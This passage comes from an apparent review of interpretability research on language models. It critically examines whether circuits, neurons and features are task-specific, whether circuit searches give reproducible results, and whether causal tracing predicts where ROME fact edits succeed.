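Low reuse is harder to interpret. The top 10% of neurons on one example is about 24,000 neurons in this model, and most of them probably have tiny effects. Mishra found that measurements of single neurons' effects barely agreed between two halves of the data, so many of these 24,000 may be in the top 10% by chance. The model could use much the same neurons each time while the rest of the top 10% changes at random.

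But noise can't account for the neuron circuits as a whole, because searches on two sets of similar questions found many of the same neurons. The ARC Easy and ARC Challenge circuits had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.56, while no other pair of tasks exceeded 0.19.

Logical expressions and indirect object identification showed almost no specificity gap. On logical expressions, four of the five models scored between 57% and 72%, where guessing would give about 50%, so they had little accuracy to lose. The result for indirect object identification is more surprising, because every model scored 100% and removing the task's neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

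Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoder features. Removing the 256 features shared by most indirect-object examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence pattern, while the features that pick the name vary between examples. This is plausible, but each example's own set was also at least four times larger than the shared set.

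Otherwise, features behaved much like neurons. The average specificity gap, as a share of the model's original accuracy, was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons. Most of this difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Li and Subramani tried larger autoencoders on three tasks, but reuse didn't improve. They call the result preliminary because it comes from a single model.

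Li and Subramani's feature circuits were about a tenth of the size of their neuron circuits, but this may be because of how they selected the components. They took 10% of all neurons, but only 10% of the features whose activation differed between the normal and corrupted prompts. That rule alone makes the feature list for each example about 8 to 22 times shorter. The size difference therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding by Arora and colleagues that neuron circuits can be as small as feature circuits.

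### Specific to a task or to a family of tasks

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in six much larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores. Then, while the model worked on each of the other 45 tasks, they replaced those neurons' values with the values from a version of the prompt that had a different answer.

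| Domain the neurons came from | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The average fall was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains, and the pattern held in every model. The neuron sets of two tasks also overlapped more within a domain (12.9% on average) than across domains (3.0%).

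These figures exclude each task's effect on itself, so all the damage within a domain was to tasks that were not used to choose the neurons. The neurons found for one arithmetic task, for example, also matter for other formal problems. This is good evidence that the neurons specialise in families of tasks rather than single tasks. Contrast localisers separated tasks less clearly. Jamaa and colleagues found that removing "arithmetic" units hurt theory of mind more than removing "theory-of-mind" units did.

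The way Han and colleagues altered the neurons could have exaggerated the separation. Swapping values does nothing to a neuron that has the same value on both versions of a prompt, even if every task needs it. But zero and mean ablation gave similar results, which makes this explanation less likely.

Tasks in the same domain also tend to share vocabulary. Physical problems mention objects and materials, and social ones mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues found that overlap reflected more than similarity of meaning between prompts. They also point out that GPT-2 represents these words but showed only a division between language and everything else. However, GPT-2 couldn't do the reasoning tasks, and attribution scores on tasks a model fails may be mostly noise, which weakens this evidence.

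*Weight Patching* (2026) found similar task-level selectivity in a smaller comparison. It located 2,000 neurons for one kind of instruction, then measured performance on six kinds with those neurons restored. Performance usually recovered most on the kind used to locate them.

### Circuits for grammar and circuits for everything else

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits made of edges, the connections between components. They took their question from neuroscience, where some researchers distinguish formal linguistic ability (getting the form of language right) from functional ability (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a story). If models separate the two, as the brain is thought to, circuits for formal tasks should resemble one another and differ from circuits for functional tasks.

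Their five formal tasks were subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she", choosing "ever" or "never", naming the category a thing belongs to, and forming plurals of invented words. The functional tasks were indirect object identification, tracking which object is in which box, recalling an object's colour, greater-than, and naming capitals. In five models, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit for each task with at least 85% faithfulness. The average circuit size ranged from 0.71% of a model's edges, for subject-verb agreement, to about 3%.

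They compared circuits in two ways. One was Jaccard overlap. The other was cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well one task's circuit performs a different task when everything outside it is ablated. These are the median results for edges:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

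Circuit overlap barely separated formal tasks from functional ones. Circuits for two formal tasks overlapped little more than circuits for a formal and a functional task. The highest overlaps were between closely related tasks, such as naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to (0.43).

Nearly all the overlaps were above chance. For example, random edges would give an overlap of about 0.006 between the circuits for subject-verb agreement and object colours. But the circuits all favoured MLP blocks, which makes random edges an easy baseline to beat. Every circuit included every MLP block, and most of the edges common to all the circuits ran from one MLP block to another. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone".

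Cross-task faithfulness gave more support for a division. Circuits did better on tasks of their own kind, and when Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group. The division was clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole components and with neurons. But the median faithfulness of a formal circuit on another formal task was only 0.11, or about a ninth of the model's performance, so the circuits within each group were far from interchangeable. Hanna and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit can score higher because it leaves out parts that work against a task.

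The backbone resembles the shared MLP blocks in Li and Subramani's study, but it affected overlap differently. When Hanna and colleagues excluded it, the circuits shrank to half their size or less, while the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. Two tasks can use the same MLP block but connect it to different heads. Comparing the circuits by component counts the block as shared and misses the difference that comparing them by edge would show.

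Hanna and colleagues also found low overlap between circuits made of whole components, which seems to contradict Li and Subramani's average overlap of 0.56. Li and Subramani's circuits were larger, at around 25% of the model, and in most models a circuit of that size has to include many heads. The two Gemma models also raise the average. Pairs of circuits in those models shared 83% and 88% of their combined components, compared with 45% to 49% in the Llama and Qwen models.

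Results for heads alone support this explanation. *K-MSHC* (2025) searched for circuits of heads in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The circuits for grammar and arithmetic overlapped by about 20% when the threshold was loose enough to admit weaker heads. When the threshold kept only the strongest heads, circuits for different tasks shared almost none.

Hanna and colleagues' neuron circuits aren't directly comparable with Li and Subramani's either, because Hanna's team counted each number that a component writes to the residual stream as a neuron. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of such outputs are far larger than circuits made of the neurons inside an MLP block.

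### Shared functions or coarse units?

There are two main explanations for why component circuits are so unspecific. Different tasks may use the same operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Or a head or an MLP block may contain several separate mechanisms, so removing it to disable one disables the others too.

The best evidence that circuits for different tasks share operations concerns attention heads. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared GPT-2 Medium's circuits for identifying an indirect object and for recalling an object's colour. The two circuits shared 78% of their heads, and the heads that copied the answer did so in both.

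The inhibition heads were also active in both tasks, but they gave a misleading signal on the colour task. When Merullo and colleagues made them behave as they do in indirect object identification, accuracy on the colour task rose sharply. Li and Subramani object that overlap between two tasks can't show whether they share a specific operation or just use a part that every task needs. This objection applies to the 78% overlap but less to the intervention, because there is no reason to expect that making such a general part behave as it does in the first task would improve accuracy on the second.

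Different sets of heads can also have a function in common. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) searched for the heads behind a model's tendency to reuse material from its prompt. Searches based on different relations between words found different heads, but each set included a component that also worked for the other relations.

Conversely, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) notes that a head involved in several tasks may produce a different output for each. How much two tasks' heads overlap is therefore a poor guide to whether the tasks use the same operation.

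The main evidence that coarse units make circuits look shared comes from the neuron results. If two tasks used MLP blocks for the same operation, their circuits should contain the same neurons from those blocks. Li and Subramani instead found almost no neuron overlap between unrelated tasks, and large specificity gaps. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, but that each domain had mostly different neurons.

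Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, make a similar argument about heads. They used singular value decomposition, which rewrites a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part detects one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. They then learned which parts they could suppress without changing the model's predictions on a task, and found that only a small fraction of the parts was needed. They conclude that a single name mover head contains several overlapping functions. But any matrix can be divided this way, so the division alone doesn't establish that the parts have different functions. That would require showing that removing one part damages performance on one task but not on another.

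For MLP blocks, then, the evidence better supports coarse units as the explanation, while at least some heads seem to perform the same operation in several tasks. Both explanations can also be true. Han and colleagues found separate neurons for different domains but partial overlap within domains, as expected if related problems use common operations.

A researcher could test this more directly by examining a single MLP block that belongs to the circuits of two unrelated tasks, such as addition and capitals. They would rank the block's neurons separately for each task, remove the top neurons for one task at a time, and measure performance on both tasks with held-out data. If the block contains separate mechanisms, removing the addition neurons might lower the addition score by 40 points and the capitals score by 3, with the reverse for the capitals neurons. If both tasks use the same operation,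 largely the same neurons should rank highest for each, and removing either set should hurt both tasks. Measuring a third, unrelated task would then show whether those neurons serve an operation the two tasks share or something the whole model needs.

The two sets of neurons would also have to harm the model's general performance equally. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), a study of which parameters help a model predict brain activity, proposes removing different numbers of parameters to track how the effect grows, and comparing sets that do equal general damage. If both sets were adjusted so that removing either one raised the loss on ordinary text by, say, 0.2 nats, neither could look specific just because it was larger or more active. Li and Subramani did not match their circuits in this way, and in the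 Gemma models the component circuits that EAP-IG found were too large for such a comparison to be very informative.

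## Would a second search find the same circuit?

If several parts of a network can do the same job, a search that returns one circuit may have missed others. Suppose a small network copies a word from earlier in its prompt. Head P finds the word and passes it to heads A and B, either of which can send it to the output without the other. The network has five edges: input to P, P to A, A to output, P to B, and B to output.

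Suppose a researcher prunes this network with ACDC, using a threshold of 0.010. Removing A's edge to the output has little effect because B still performs the task. On one sample of prompts the measured shift is 0.009, so the search removes A's edge and then keeps B's, the only route left. On another sample the shift is 0.011, so the search keeps A's edge and removes B's.

Each search returns three edges, and both circuits reproduce the network's answers perfectly. They have one edge in common, from the input to P, and five edges between them:

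Jaccard overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit = 1/5 = 0.2

A reader who saw only this number might mistake the circuits for different mechanisms, and a test of necessity wouldn't correct that. Removing either circuit also removes the edge from the input to P, which both routes need, so the network fails completely and each circuit looks necessary.

### Common words and rare words

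Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for this problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model had to continue with the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often each word appears in Pythia's training data, and matched the bands on word length. A fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. The rule for finding the answer was the same in every condition.

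Running ACDC on three separate samples of prompts for each condition in each model gave 75 circuits. Every circuit outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and removing it left accuracy at or near zero. The smallest model got only 30% to 67% of the prompts right when intact, so its results are less reliable than those of the other four, which scored at least 92.9%.

At first the circuits looked specialised. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges than circuits for common words. In the largest, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two commoner ones, but circuits found on the commoner bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Circuits from the same band also overlapped more than circuits from different bands, as the first two columns of figures show:

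| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

However, changing the band affected overlap very little compared with repeating the search. In the largest model, two searches on different prompts from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, and 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches. Yet these circuits were interchangeable, keeping 99% to 102% of their accuracy on average when tested on the prompts from another search in the same band. Circuits lost an average of only one to three points when tested on other bands.

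How much the circuits shared depends on how strictly we define sharing. The edges that appeared in all five conditions gave 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. The edges that appeared in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The invented network suggests why the edges common to all five do so badly. If searches choose different routes, the edges they all share may not include any complete route.

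One of the paper's main arguments against specialisation is weaker than it looks. Bayat Makou and colleagues added each band's own edges to the strict core and compared how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. In the largest model, it rose by 75.6 points on the band itself and 73.3 on the others. They define a band's own edges as those found in no other condition, and elsewhere report that such edges add almost nothing. But these gains equal the whole difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuit. The test therefore seems to have added every edge outside the core, including many that other bands share, and those shared edges would help the other bands too.

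They also swapped internal states at the last word between prompts from different bands, and the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. This is again less informative than it sounds, because in two of those models the swap worked best at the last layer, where the state already contains the answer. Swapping it there shows little about how the model found the answer. The accuracies in the table, which don't depend on either test, are the best evidence that the circuits do much the same thing.

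Word frequency can confound a comparison between tasks. Suppose a researcher finds that a circuit for medical questions is larger than a circuit for everyday questions, and that their overlap is 0.4. The medical questions contain rarer words, which might explain the larger circuit. Two searches on the same set of questions might also produce an overlap that low. To separate these explanations, the researcher would have to match the words on frequency, repeat both searches, and test each circuit on the other set of questions.

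### Keeping an edge or keeping everything a component sends

The same circuit can get very different scores depending on which connections the test leaves intact. Suppose a head has 200 outgoing edges and the search selects one. Edge-level evaluation keeps that edge and ablates the other 199, while source-level evaluation keeps all 200 because the head belongs to the circuit.

In the largest Pythia model, the strict core, a deliberately incomplete circuit, had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, an inflation of 85 points. In the smallest model the inflation was 22 points. But the full circuits in the four larger models already averaged 88% to 96% at edge level, so source-level evaluation could have added at most about 12 points to their averages.

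Source-level evaluation can thus make an incomplete circuit look complete. It can also hide differences between circuits, since two circuits that select different edges from the same heads become identical once all the heads' edges are restored. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies evaluate whole components or sources. For instance, the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found between two tasks measures shared heads, so it doesn't show how many connections the tasks share.

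### Could the tests have found a real difference?

A finding of no specialisation means little if the tests would have missed specialisation that was there. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten four-layer transformers on a task with two rules, with a cue at the start of the prompt indicating which one applied. One rule required the model to find a token earlier in the prompt and copy the token that followed it. The other required it to ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

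Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while removing the MLP blocks after the first layer did the reverse. The team therefore knew before searching for circuits that these six models used different components for the two rules.

The searches detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789 and worked equally well on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211 and averaged 57.7% on each other's prompts, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. This is good evidence that the method can detect a large difference, but weaker evidence that it can detect a small one, because the team kept only models in which the two rules were cleanly separated.

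The test could have missed a small own-band advantage. Depending on the model, the advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all word positions together, so the study couldn't tell whether two bands used the same edge at different positions. The study also couldn't detect separate mechanisms inside one head or MLP block.

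A second task gave similar results. The model had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject, with a noun of the opposite number in between. Bayat Makou and colleagues found another 75 circuits and compared three bands matched for word length. Circuits did 0.2 to 1.9 points better on their own band, and only the 410-million-parameter model's advantage was significant after correction for testing five models. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger this time.

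### Tied scores in circuits for proofs

Even the rule for breaking ties can determine whether two models seem to share a circuit. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models of 416 million parameters to write the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Four tasks, such as proving "p and q" from proofs of p and q, were atomic, meaning that each needed a single rule. Five, such as proving "(p and q) or r" from the same proofs, were compositional, meaning that each combined rules. The problems within each task used the same rules but had different names and irrelevant premises.

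Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were held at zero during training. They ranked each model's 1,024 attention heads by how many of the circuit's connections passed through them, took the top ten, and found an average overlap of 0.67 between the models on one set of problems. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties in numerical order. If hundreds of heads are tied, this rule tends to pick the same low-numbered heads in both models, whatever those heads do. Breaking ties at random, with the same models, circuits and scores, reduced the overlap to 0.028.

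The lower figure isn't evidence that the models work differently either, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and two models could follow the same procedure using heads with different numbers. Sheng and Fu largely avoided this problem by also comparing groups of connections defined by features such as layer and type of component. The overlap between models was 0.163 for these groups, compared with 0.155 for random groups drawn in proportion to their scores.

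A high overlap can be just as misleading without a random baseline. Two searches on the same sparse model produced groups that overlapped by nearly 0.8, but random groups of equal size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77, presumably because there were few groups to choose from.

### Components that only compositional proofs need

Sheng and Fu also tested what particular parts of a circuit do. They took the circuit for each compositional task, excluded every component it shared with the circuits for the matching atomic tasks, and called the rest the bridge. If models need extra components to combine rules, removing the bridge should damage compositional proofs but not atomic ones.

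In the sparse model, after further training by reinforcement learning, replacing all the bridge components with average values lowered accuracy on every compositional task, by between 5.5 and 68 points. Accuracy on the atomic tasks stayed at 99.5% or above. The results were mixed in the ordinary model, where removing the bridge left accuracy unchanged on two of the five tasks and lowered it by half a point on a third.

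A matched control gave more complicated results. Sheng and Fu removed part of the bridge, then removed an equal number of non-bridge components of the same types, from the same layers and with similar selection scores. They repeated this with three random draws. The table gives the sparse model's accuracy on the compositional tasks. The last column is explained below.

| Statement to prove | Intact | Whole bridge removed | Part of bridge removed | Matched non-bridge components removed | Relative selectivity (points) |
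|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or r | 100% | 93% | 96.5–97% | 1–8.5% | −0.4 |
| (p or q) and r | 99.5% | 94% | 94–94.5% | 0–1% | −11.2 |
| (p and q) or (r and s) | 99% | 46% | 79–85.5% | 0% | +16.8 |
| (p and q) and r | 99.5% | 40.5% | 80.5–86% | 0% | +16.9 |
| (p or q) or r | 97.5% | 29.5% | 84–92% | 0% | +12.2 |

Selectivity is the drop on the compositional task minus the average drop on its two atomic tasks. Relative selectivity is the bridge components' selectivity minus the matched components' selectivity. It was clearly positive for three tasks, clearly negative for one, and indistinguishable from zero for the fifth.

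Removing the matched components did far more damage overall, reducing compositional accuracy to almost nothing and atomic accuracy to between 0% and 41%. This isn't surprising given how Sheng and Fu chose them. A component with a selection score as high as a bridge component's would also have entered the compositional circuit, and if it isn't part of the bridge, it must belong to an atomic circuit. The control therefore removed components that both kinds of proof use.

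This also makes relative selectivity hard to interpret. When removing components reduces accuracy to zero on both kinds of task, selectivity is close to zero however important those components are. For "(p or q) and r", the matched components scored as more selective than the bridge because the atomic tasks kept some accuracy after the removal, not because the components were specialised for combining rules. The raw accuracies are easier to interpret. In this model, the bridge matters for compositional proofs and hardly at all for atomic ones, while the shared components matter more for both.

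Sheng and Fu also report that the models that gained most from reinforcement learning had the largest bridges. But only two training conditions produced large gains, and the one that gained more (31 points against 25) had the smaller bridge (16% of the circuit against 34%).

Another of their controls shows that a circuit found for a different task can preserve most of a model's correct answers. On the compositional tasks, keeping only the circuits for the matching atomic tasks preserved 92% of the sparse model's correct answers. Keeping circuits for the wrong atomic tasks preserved 72%, compared with 33% for random components matched by size and layer. The wrong circuits presumably did so well because all the tasks share a format.

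### Every circuit in a tiny network

Researchers can't check every possible circuit in a language model, so they can't know how many others would have passed the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

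"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" ran every possible circuit in a small network as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each of these circuits had about 536 valid explanations, where an explanation assigns a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in a way that fits its activations.

A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, writing down two such procedures and then looking for neurons that carried out their steps. They tested whether changing a step in the procedure always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each procedure,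 so by this causal standard the same network was following both.

The count of 85 circuits probably overstates how different they are, because adding an idle neuron to a perfect circuit can give another perfect circuit. Idle neurons don't explain why two procedures both matched the network perfectly, though. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit didn't identify a single explanation either, and they question why a quite different explanation should be rejected for having one extra node.

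The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models have far more parameters but also learn far more tasks, so these trends don't show which effect would dominate.

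Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over from toy networks to language models, but argue that anyone who believes it disappears should show why. Their largest test used a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report several faithful circuits for one task in a real language model. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for every edge that the first circuit had used. The new search had to balance this penalty against three other aims: doing the task, using few edges, and leaving the rest of the network unable to do the task.

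On indirect object identification in GPT-2, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 100% of examples. The two circuits shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Despite the penalty, that is still about twice the roughly 46 shared edges expected by chance.

Chen and colleagues then found 20 circuits for the task. The set of edges common to all the circuits shrank as more were added. They also found a circuit with just three edges, and the search could still find another good circuit when they ruled out any one of those edges. They conclude that no edge is essential and that the model normally supports many separate mechanisms for the task. They distinguish this from self-repair, in which a backup takes over only after damage.

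The paper's own figures cast some doubt on this conclusion. Removing the first circuit cut accuracy to 46.2%, no better than guessing between two names, yet the remaining network contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. If the second circuit were a working alternative in the normal model, it might be expected to preserve some of the performance. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the roughly 30,000 edges outside both circuits are removed.

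A search that can keep or remove any of about 32,500 edges may assemble a circuit that does the task in a way the intact model never does. The result is strong evidence that faithfulness doesn't identify a unique circuit, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 ordinarily runs many separate mechanisms at once.

### Claims that need only one circuit, and claims that need the only one

If removing a circuit makes the task fail, the intact model needs something in that set of edges, even if another search finds a different circuit. In the invented network, the edge from the input to P is necessary whichever route the search returns. Similarly, removing the bridge components from the sparse Lean model damaged compositional proofs, and this result holds whether or not another search would select those components.

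The result doesn't extend to each edge in the set. It also doesn't show that the set is the only circuit for the task, because one successful search provides no evidence about untested alternatives.

Different edges are also poor evidence of different mechanisms. In the Pythia models, circuits with an overlap below 0.4 did the same job almost equally well. To claim that two circuits are different mechanisms, a researcher should show that each fails on the other's prompts, as the circuits for copying and memorised answers did. The researcher should still compare the overlap between the two circuits with the overlap between circuits from repeated searches for the same task.

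Méloux and colleagues point out that several incompatible explanations may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict or control a network's behaviour. Such disagreement is a greater problem for someone who wants to know which procedure the network follows.

### Averaging repeated searches

One reply is that the instability comes mostly from the search, so repeating the search would reveal a stable circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the edges that most of the searches select.

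The results partly support this. Between 57% and 82% of the edges found in all five conditions appeared in every repeated search, compared with about 1% of the edges found in only one condition. The stable edges also made sense for a copying task. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head belonged to the strict core. Combining repeated searches raised accuracy by about five points.

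Averaging can remove noise, but it can't show that the stable circuit is the only one. Suppose the measurements in the invented network slightly favour B, so 70% of searches choose it. With enough searches, a majority vote will return B every time, and the result will look reproducible even though A works just as well. If there were three equally good routes, each chosen by a third of searches, a majority vote would discard all three and keep only the edge from the input to P, which can't do the task alone. Repeated searches with the same method also share its biases. Ordinary searches in Pythia kept finding a common core, but Chen and colleagues' searches in GPT-2 found other circuits once a penalty pushed them away from the first.

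Reporting how often each edge was selected would preserve information that is lost in a majority vote. In the example, A's edges would appear in 30% of searches and never together with B's, which would suggest that A and B were alternatives. The researcher could then remove A and B from the intact network, first separately and then together. If the copying stopped only when both were removed, the network would have two routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't run this kind of test, and they acknowledge that their results can't distinguish redundancy in the model from a search choosing among several equally good edges.

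## Does a successful edit show where a behaviour is stored?

Researchers often test a localisation claim by editing a few weights or activations where they think a behaviour is stored, then checking whether the behaviour changes as intended. If they edit one layer and the model then places the Space Needle in Paris, they might naturally conclude that the layer held the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

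A successful edit shows where a behaviour is stored only if an equally good edit somewhere else would have failed. Suppose an edit to 16 chosen attention heads raises a model's share of truthful answers from 40% to 70%. If the best edits to 16 other heads raise it only to 45%, the chosen heads are special in some way. If those edits also reach 70%, the experiment shows only that editing many parts of the network can change the answers.

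### Tracing a fact and editing it

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known example. It located facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, with causal tracing, a form of denoising that corrupts the prompt with random noise. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", the researcher adds noise to the numbers that encode the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model usually stops answering "Seattle". The researcher then resets the state at one token and one layer to its value from the run without noise.

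The score for the restored state is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(right answer, with noise and one state restored) − P(right answer, with noise)

In an invented example, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.90 to 0.05, and restoring one state raises it to 0.65, an indirect effect of 0.60. Repeating this for every token and layer produces a map of indirect effects, and tracing locates the fact where the effect is largest.

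Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later moves the result to the end of the sentence.

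They tested this with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats an MLP block's second weight matrix, W, as a lookup table in which a pattern of neuron activations (the key) retrieves an output (the value). To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME does the following:

1. It finds the key k by averaging the neurons' activations at the subject's last token over a set of short texts that end with the subject.
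2. It searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a".
3. It changes W so that k retrieves v, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here C summarises the keys from Wikipedia text, and Λ is proportional to v − Wk, the gap between the desired output and the current one.

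Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one almost every time, and did so on 96.4% of paraphrases. On similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at other layers and tokens. Edits generalised best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18, and they took this as confirmation that facts are stored there. The comparison partly supplies the missing premise, but it has two weaknesses. The search for v finds an output that produces "Paris" without locating the old fact, so it could succeed at a layer that had no part in recalling "Seattle". The results are also averages, so middle layers could be the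 best place to edit every fact, including facts that tracing locates elsewhere.

Meng and colleagues conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. If so, a successful edit at one of these layers can't show which one originally stored the fact.

### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability it achieved:

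rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

Edits at layer 6 did not work better on facts that tracing locates there, although they should if editing works by overwriting a stored fact. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative at that layer (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers.

Hase and colleagues then used regression to test what predicts the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Knowing where tracing had located a fact therefore added 0.1 percentage points to the variance explained by the choice of layer.

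These figures are less decisive than they look, because ROME averaged above 96% at every layer except the last. The choice of layer probably explains so much of the variance mainly because edits at the last layer do worse, which leaves little else for tracing to explain. The results for paraphrases are a better test, because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance and left most of it unexplained. Tracing added just 2.4 percentage points.

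Hase and colleagues also tested whether tracing is more useful for other kinds of edit, trying four editing methods on each of five tasks. The table uses their example of a university in Madrid and shows, for each task, the method that tracing helped most.

| Task | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by layer | Points added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 77.5% | 0.2 |
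| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when the subject was noised | 29.4% | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 64.3% | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 42.4% | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely even though the subject is noised | 63.4% | 3.2 |

Causal tracing helped most with fact forcing, where the subject is noised and the goal is to recover the right answer, as in tracing itself. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the tracing result to choose the layer.

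Hase and colleagues checked whether tracing adds little because most facts are spread over many layers, so that any edit hits part of the fact. For ROME, tracing still added only 0.2 points on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong, because in their view it concerns where a model's internal states carry a fact, while editing concerns where best to intervene. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up at others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, a localisation claim is neither supported by a successful edit nor refuted if it fails to predict editing success. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, similarly treats evidence about location as only one input to deciding which parameters to change.

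### Choosing layers in newer models

The best layer to edit seems to depend more on the model than on the fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) compared editing each fact at its own best layer with editing every fact at the single layer that worked best across the dataset, using GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. On one standard set of questions, the single layer gave a rewrite accuracy of 96.7% to 99.9%, at most 2.4 points below the accuracy with each fact's own best layer. On WikiBio, a harder dataset, the gap was 6 to 8 points in two of the models.

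Causal tracing located GPT-J's facts at many different layers, so people who rely on tracing can't easily explain a single best layer by saying that the model stores all its facts in one place.

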